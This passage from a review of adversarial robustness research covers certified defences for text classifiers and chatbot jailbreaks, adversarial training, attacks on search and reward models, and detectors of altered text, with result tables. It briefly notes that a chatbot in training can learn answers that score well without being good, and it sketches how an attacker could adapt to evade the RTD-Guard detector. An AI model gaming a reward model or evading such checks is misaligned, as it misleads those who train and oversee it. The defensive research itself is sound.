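Most recent work on large models adapts these voting methods. *CluCERT* (2025) first removes less informative tokens, then uses WordNet and embeddings to choose synonyms for the random rewrites, which takes less computation than generating them with a language model. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) aims to certify that a chatbot resists attempts to get past its safety training. It assumes that an attacker can change the user's message but not the developer's instructions.

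*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) gives a single guarantee that covers both a change to a text and a small numerical change to a second input. The method corrupts each token of an added suffix with a fixed probability. For common ways of corrupting tokens, the guarantee depends on how much the attacker may change but not on which words they choose, so one calculation covers every suffix within the limit.

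These methods suit decisions with a few possible outcomes, such as whether a message is harmful. A vote is much harder to define for free text, because 100 rewrites of a question can produce 100 differently worded answers. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that certifying a whole system that generates text and follows instructions is still difficult.

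*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) studies random changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning, and finds that they shift a model's internal values in a consistent direction. Correcting for this shift recovered much of the lost performance and increased the share of examples that could be certified, without retraining the model. The guarantee covers ordinary variation in how people write, so the model may still fail against an attacker who searches for the rare wording that does the most damage.

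### What the list of edits covers

Every certificate depends on a list or rule that defines the permitted edits. The list may leave out real paraphrases or include words that change the meaning.

Li and colleagues measured what happens when attackers use words outside SAFER's synonym list. Under the TextFooler attack, SAFER classified 46.6% of news stories correctly when it used the attacker's synonyms, and 31.8% when it used a different list. On long film reviews, SAFER with a different list got 39.5% right, far below the 87.35% that Ye and colleagues had certified. Li and colleagues averaged scores instead of counting votes, so they did not test exactly the same classifier. Even if they had, the result would not contradict the proof, which doesn't cover words outside the list.

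The list of edits that a certificate covers can also be too broad. If a sentiment classifier is certified against any one-letter change to "The plot is not dull", it must give "The plot is now dull" the same label, so one of the two labels must be wrong. This matters less when classifying news by topic, because changing one letter seldom changes a story's topic.

Jia and colleagues took their substitutes from the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, with some stricter rules, because readers had usually given texts edited this way their original labels. In the surveys described earlier, readers agreed much less often that such substitutes keep the meaning. The 74.2% is therefore guaranteed only for substitutions from a list of neighbouring words, some of which may change what a review says.

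### Adversarial training

Adversarial training offers no mathematical guarantee but is easier to apply. In the simplest form, developers attack their own classifier, add the altered texts to the training data with their original labels, and retrain the classifier. When Lei and colleagues did this in 2019 with a fifth of their training texts, a recurrent classifier's accuracy on business reviews rose from 30.0% to 46.7% under attack and from 96.4% to 97.3% on unaltered reviews. The method depends on edits that preserve meaning, because if an attack changes "good" to "bad" and the text keeps its original label, the classifier learns from a wrong label.

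Other versions change the embeddings instead of the words. FreeLB follows the gradient for a few small steps to find nearby embeddings that increase the error, then trains the model on them. FreeLB++, by Li and colleagues, removes the limit on how far the embeddings can move and takes up to 30 steps.

They compared eleven defences on BERT, including FreeLB++. TextFooler could change up to 30% of the words in a news story or 10% in a film review, and the number of queries was limited to 50 per word of text. The table shows some of the results:

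| Defence | News, unaltered | News, attacked | Queries | Film reviews, unaltered | Film reviews, attacked | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 317 | 92.1% | 10.3% | 488 |
| Altered texts added to training | 94.4% | 38.6% | 405 | 91.9% | 19.0% | 837 |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 382 | 93.0% | 29.4% | 605 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 419 | 93.2% | 45.3% | 1,026 |
| SAFER (averaged scores) | 94.3% | 31.8% | 350 | 91.5% | 39.5% | 1,702 |
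| RanMASK (hides random words) | 91.7% | 37.9% | 583 | 92.3% | 22.0% | 1,493 |

FreeLB++ did best against TextFooler and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered text. It needs more computation during training, because every batch requires many gradient calculations, but not during prediction. RanMASK did better against BERT-Attack on news text (49.5%, compared with 41.8%), so the ranking depends on the attack.

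The attacks searched for new texts to fool each defended model, which is a fairer test than reusing texts that had fooled the original. But they were standard programs that nobody had redesigned to exploit a particular defence. The similarity threshold of 0.84 was also loose, so some of the remaining "errors" may have been correct answers to texts whose meaning had changed.

### Training search and reward models

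Tamber and colleagues examined whether training against one attack helps against others. Besides HotFlip, they attacked their search model, reranker and reward model with simple typing errors and shuffled words, with plausible words from a language model, and by inserting an unrelated sentence into a good text to raise its score. The best overall defence combined training on HotFlip edits, simple errors, inserted text and altered embeddings. The table gives attack success rates before and after this training:

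| Attack | Search model | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 100% → 100% | 97.9% → 94.5% | 95.3% → 64.7% |
| Simple errors | 99.7% → 93.5% | 94.2% → 80.8% | 93.3% → 62.7% |
| Plausible words | 100% → 100% | 93.8% → 92.4% | 99.3% → 97.0% |
| Inserted sentence | 31.2% → 10.4% | 21.1% → 0.3% | 2.3% → 0.03% |

Performance on ordinary tasks barely changed. The search model's score rose from 57.0 to 57.7 and the reranker's from 61.5 to 62.4, while the reward model's fell from 63.3 to 62.9.

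The "plausible words" row is the most informative because the training did not include that attack, which still succeeded at least 92% of the time. Training on a single attack also transferred unevenly to others. Training on word swaps often did little against inserted sentences, and training on paraphrases gave little protection against any attack.

Success rates alone understate the benefit, since these attacks could take up to 512 steps and test 256 candidates at each step. The average number of steps HotFlip needed against the reward model rose from 94 to 272. Excluding failed attacks, which count as 512 steps, the average rose from about 73 to about 141. An attacker with a limited number of queries would therefore fail more often. Tamber and colleagues warn that tests with smaller attack budgets can also make a model look more robust than it is.

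Each attack ran against the newly trained model, and HotFlip could use the model's gradients, so this test is tougher than most. However, the edits could change the meaning, so 80 well-chosen replacements may have turned a poor answer into a better one, and a higher score from the reward model would then be correct.

The study used the reward models to train chatbots and did not attack text generators directly. This tests a related problem, because a chatbot in training can learn to write answers that score well without being good. A language model compared answers from two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. It rated the answer from the version trained with the more robust reward model better 46% of the time and the other answer better 40% to 43% of the time, with the rest tied. The chatbot's answers therefore improved slightly, but this does not show that it resists altered prompts.

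### Detecting altered text

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to identify altered texts before anyone relies on the answer. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to recognise which words in a sentence another model has replaced. It hides the five words that ELECTRA rates most likely to have been replaced, runs the classifier again, and flags the text if the classifier's confidence in its first answer changes by more than about 0.3. In one example, the classifier labelled an altered sports story "Sci/Tech" with 63% confidence, but labelled it "Sports" with 98% confidence once the suspicious words were hidden.

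Zhu and colleagues compared detectors on news stories, with each one set to flag 10% of unaltered texts by mistake:

| Detector | TextFooler edits caught | BAE edits caught | Time for 2,444 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 69.5% | 23.0% | 123 s |
| Replacing rare words (FGWS) | 82.4% | 65.0% | 78 s |
| Hiding words with high gradients (GradMask) | 95.4% | 90.6% | 168 s |
| Deleting each word in turn (WDR) | 96.5% | 91.4% | 384 s |
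| RTD-Guard | 97.5% | 98.1% | 35 s |

RTD-Guard's strong result on BAE makes sense because BAE takes its replacements from a masked language model, and ELECTRA was trained on examples whose replacements also came from one.

Where altered texts are rare, false alarms would outnumber real detections, as they would with suspicious readers. If 1% of messages were altered, only about 9% of the messages RTD-Guard flagged would be altered.

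Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, try to detect altered texts from instability inside the classifier. Their program hides up to 20 important words one at a time and measures how far the classifier's internal representation of the text moves. On average, it moved about twice as far for altered texts as for ordinary ones. A small network uses these movements to decide whether the text is altered.

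Tuck and Verma describe the detector's accuracy as over 85%. It averaged about 88% across their 18 tests but fell below 85% in five of them, with a low of 75.5% for BERT-Attack on film reviews. The method also needs access to the classifier's internals and labelled examples of attacks to learn from.

The detector can fail badly on an unfamiliar kind of attack. A version trained only on misspellings had an F1 score of 0.943 on misspellings but 0.649 on BERT-Attack. F1 combines the share of altered texts that are flagged with the share of flags that are correct. If half the test texts were altered, flagging every text would score higher, at 0.667.

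Neither study tested attackers who adapted to the detector. Zhu and colleagues used an existing collection of texts that had fooled an undefended BERT, and Tuck and Verma ran standard attacks on the classifier alone. ELECTRA is public, so an attacker could use it to reject any replacement it flags as suspicious, or keep editing until the classifier still gives the wrong answer with five words hidden. These conditions would probably make attacks harder to find, but the experiments do not measure how much harder.
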